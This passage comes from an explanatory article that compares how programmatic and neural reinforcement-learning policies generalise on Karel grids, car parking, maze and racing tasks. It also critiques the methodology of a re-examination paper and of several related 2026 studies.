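| Harvester (collect every marker) | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

These results are much stronger evidence than the racing results. The last column averages 30 training runs, and the standard deviation on the first four tasks is zero, so every run transferred perfectly on those tasks. LEAPS transferred perfectly only on the two tasks that Trivedi and colleagues chose for their main comparison, and its scores fell sharply on TopOff and Harvester.

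LEAPS is a fairly weak representative of programmatic methods, though. Carvalho and colleagues' hill climbing scored 1.00 on all of these tasks at their original size, including Harvester. The re-examination would have been more informative if it had also tested the programs found by hill climbing on the large grids.

The large Harvester test may also be impossible to pass. The grid has about 10,000 squares, and the robot needs one action to pick up each marker and another to move on. Collecting every marker would take nearly 20,000 actions, but the test was limited to 10,000 steps. If every action counts as a step, even a perfect policy could collect only about half of the markers. The network's score of 0.04 is still very poor, and it had already struggled on the small grid.

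The network's success on the other tasks is less surprising given how few different inputs it can receive. Four yes-or-no readings have 16 combinations, and there are five possible last actions, so after the first step of a run there are only 80 possible inputs. A huge maze consists of the same corridors and junctions as a small one, so the network has already practised nearly every decision it makes in the new test grid.

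With inputs this limited, somebody could also print the whole network as an 80-row table and check each row. That makes a neural policy about as easy to verify as a program, whatever its weights look like.

### Parking remains hard for both

On the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural policies with gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars. They then tested each policy from 100 starting states with gaps of 11 to 12 units.

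| Result | State machines | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in the test | 16% | 18% |

The neural policies have a very slightly higher average success rate in the test. But in the racing experiment, the researchers counted transfer only among policies that had learned the training task. By that standard, the programs generalise better here, because both state machines that were perfect in training stayed perfect in the test, and none of the six perfect networks did. If the type of policy made no difference, a split like this would occur by chance one time in 28. The groups are tiny, and such patterns are easy to find after the fact, but this is probably the best evidence in the re-examination that the type of policy matters.

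The state machines did much worse than in the original paper, where Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training. If only 2 in 30 runs are perfect, five runs will include at least one perfect run about 29% of the time. Inala and colleagues may have been a little lucky, or the new runs may have used worse settings.

### Mazes that need a queue

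Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better on tasks that require data structures such as stacks and queues, which are hard for neural networks to learn. They propose a benchmark called SparseMaze. Ordinary Karel mazes have narrow corridors, so a robot can escape by following the wall on its right. In SparseMaze, the corridors are two squares wide and the robot should find the shortest path to the goal.

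FunSearch, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the better versions, produced a breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This standard algorithm examines a maze's squares in order of their distance from the start and keeps a queue of those it has yet to examine. The queue grows with the maze, whereas a recurrent network has to fit everything it remembers into a hidden state of fixed size. The program scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 grids, while a recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

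The comparison is unfair, however, and breaks the paper's own rule that both kinds of policy should have equally sparse inputs. The task is meant for an agent that can sense only the squares around it, but the winning program reads the positions of the goal and all the walls, then plans its entire route before the first move. A fair test would either give the network the same map or limit the program to the four local readings. With only those readings, breadth-first search would not work as written, because the robot can't jump between distant squares to examine them. The program's score also comes from a single run of FunSearch.

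The example does illustrate an advantage that transfer tests can't measure. Breadth-first search provably finds a shortest path on any finite grid, so anyone who has checked that the code implements it correctly has a guarantee for mazes of every size without testing larger ones. That check takes some care even here. The printed code is meant to mark the starting square as visited, but it stores the row and column as two separate numbers instead of one position. The error is harmless because the search will at most visit the starting square a second time.

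Rajabpour and colleagues mention verifiability as a separate reason to prefer programs but don't test it. The cautious racing networks still have 29 continuous inputs, so nobody can list their decisions in a table, and nobody has proved anything about them. An SMT solver proved a smoothness property of one PROPEL racing program in 0.49 seconds. A designer who needs a proof may still want the program even if a network transfers just as well.

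### What the named inputs contribute

The successful policies on all three problems used inputs that keep their meaning when the task changes. "The way in front is clear" means the same on every grid, and the distance to the car in front means the same in every parking space. The people who chose these inputs had already solved much of the generalisation problem. The Karel results suggest that a network can benefit from such inputs as much as a program can, so they support using named inputs more than they support using programs.

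Programs may still be better at selecting inputs. The Karel network did well because people had cut its inputs down to four readings. In racing, the program search selected two of the 29 sensors without human guidance about which mattered. A network normally uses every input it receives, including ones that were related to the right action only by coincidence during training. Rajabpour and colleagues think this explains many failures to transfer.

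Reducing the inputs can also lower performance. On the small Harvester grid, a network given all the inputs scored 0.90, while the one given four readings and its last action scored 0.59. Someone has to decide in advance which inputs the policy can do without, and the information that helps most on the training task may be what prevents the policy from transferring.

None of these experiments measured how well a programmatic policy transfers when its inputs come from a camera. The simulator's readings were as accurate on each new track as on the old one, but a feature extractor trained on pictures of one track might misjudge positions on another with different scenery or light, which would limit how well the program transfers.

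### Newer comparisons

Rajabpour and colleagues presented *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a revised version of their paper, at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning test tasks unlike the training tasks.) They now argue that a type of policy generalises if some policy of that type generalises and the search can find it. In their view, the older programming languages could express much the same policies as networks, so the difference in generalisation came from the search.

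Inala and colleagues had already said nearly the same of their state machines in 2020, writing that the class contained a "right" policy for all environments and that this policy could be learned from limited data. These two conditions separate two kinds of failure: either the class contains no policy that generalises, or training doesn't find it. They also come close to restating the question, since any policy that generalises must exist and have been found. The state machines illustrate the second kind of failure, because when Inala and colleagues tuned one directly by numerical optimisation, without their teacher, it performed poorly even in training.

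The racing case shows that a better search isn't always the remedy. Under the original reward, a reckless driver earned more on the training track than a careful one, so a perfect search would have chosen the reckless driver. To prevent this, the designer would have had to change the reward or limit the policy. A restrictive sketch limits the policy, perhaps preventing reckless driving only by accident.

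Several other papers from 2026 compare networks with programs written by language models. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes both the policies and a series of increasingly difficult environments. Standard neural methods scored close to zero in the harder environments, even with the full state available. But the networks had trained on those environments, so they failed to learn rather than to transfer. The Karel networks that did badly on large grids also had full observation. The language model, too, consistently failed when asked to write a policy for the hardest environment straight away.

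*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) controls for inputs by giving its programs the same observations as the neural policies they compete with. One of its tests runs the policies on 100 random seeds not used in development. However, the coding agent that writes the programs first reads the environment's source code, so a program may do well because the agent had already seen the rules, which the neural policies had to discover by trial and error.

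*Code to Control* (2026) asks whether programs remain effective when the environment's dynamics change, for instance if gravity were stronger. This differs from transfer to a new track or a larger grid because the same action has different effects. A program with fixed constants could be at a disadvantage. The acceleration program's coefficients, for example, suit one particular car.

Networks can handle some changes of this kind. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) describes a single neural policy that drives 100 unseen vehicles in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. The policy isn't given the car's identity and has to adapt from its recent experience. The paper doesn't compare it with a programmatic policy, but the result makes it hard to argue that neural drivers can't generalise. A program could in principle do something similar by estimating the car's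 response from past readings and adjusting its coefficients, although it would probably need a longer memory than five readings.
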